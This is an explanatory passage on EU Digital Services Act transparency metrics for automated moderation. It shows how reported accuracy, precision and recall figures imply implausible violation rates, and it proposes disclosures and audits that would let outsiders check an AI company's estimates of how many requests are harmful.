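The EU's Digital Services Act, which governs how online services deal with illegal and forbidden content, requires them to publish "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation. Wei and colleagues argued that this should mean precision and recall, because literal accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is almost uninformative when violations are rare. The classifier in the invented log judges 99.88% of requests correctly, slightly less than the 99.9% that a classifier would get right by never flagging anything.

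The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) has required services to use a standard reporting template since July 2025. They must give the accuracy, precision and recall of each automated system and explain how they calculated these figures. They must also give a measure of exposure, such as the percentage of views that went to violating content, which is close to what Pinterest estimates. The largest platforms report every six months and break the accuracy figures down by language, while other services report yearly.

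Davy, in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, calls the accuracy information that platforms have provided so far "essentially meaningless". The standard template hasn't fixed this. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures from the first reports to use it, which cover the second half of 2025. If a platform calculated all three on the same set of items, they also determine what share of that set was violating:

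$$\text{share violating} = \frac{1-\text{accuracy}}{(1-\text{recall}) + \text{recall}\times\dfrac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}}$$

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share violating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | Under 1% |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | 1.1% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 74% |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | 96% |
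| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 145% |

It is implausible that 74% of Pinterest's posts or 96% of TikTok's videos break the rules, so these platforms probably measured recall on items that were already under suspicion, which would make it look much higher than it is across all content. Snapchat's three figures can't describe the same set of items, though averaging over several systems might explain them. YouTube's recall implies that its automated systems catch 3 in every 2,000 violations, while its recall for ads is 0.9996, so YouTube presumably calculated the two differently.

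The template's wording may be partly to blame. It refers to precision and recall "for automatically removed content", but recall depends on the violations that nobody removed. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, point out that a platform could define accuracy as the share of its decisions not overturned on appeal, then raise that figure by granting fewer appeals.

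### Publishing enough for outsiders to check

An AI company could do better than this without revealing anyone's conversations. Anthropic already publishes a report under the Act. For a prevalence estimate, a company would need to publish:

- the policy it applied, and whether it counted requests, conversations or accounts;
- how many requests each group contained, how many it labelled and how many of those were harmful;
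- which traffic it couldn't sample, and how much of it there was;
- the labeller's error rates, and how many examples it used to measure them.

With the second item, anyone could recompute the estimate and its standard error. If the samples contained 159, 34 and 5 harmful requests, the estimate would be 159 + 34 × 10 + 5 × 99 = 994. Publishing the group sizes might help an attacker slightly, but the company wouldn't have to reveal the scores that separate the groups.

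Outside evidence can then contradict the estimate. Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, note that every confirmed miss puts a limit on recall, however few people report misses. If a classifier caught *T* harmful requests and reports from victims or police have confirmed *C* others that it missed, then

$$\text{recall} \le \frac{T}{T+C}$$

With 159 cases caught and 100 misses confirmed, recall is at most 61%, so a company that had published 80% would have to explain the difference. A lack of reported misses wouldn't show that the 80% was right.

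Outsiders can't check the labels from published counts, so the company would have to let an independent auditor see some of the sampled requests. Rereading all 198 requests that the labeller marked harmful would take the auditor a few hours, but looking for harmful requests that the labeller missed would take longer. If the labeller had missed five in the lowest sample, the estimate would be about 500 too low, and an auditor who reread a random 1,000 of the requests marked harmless would have only about a 40% chance of finding any of them.
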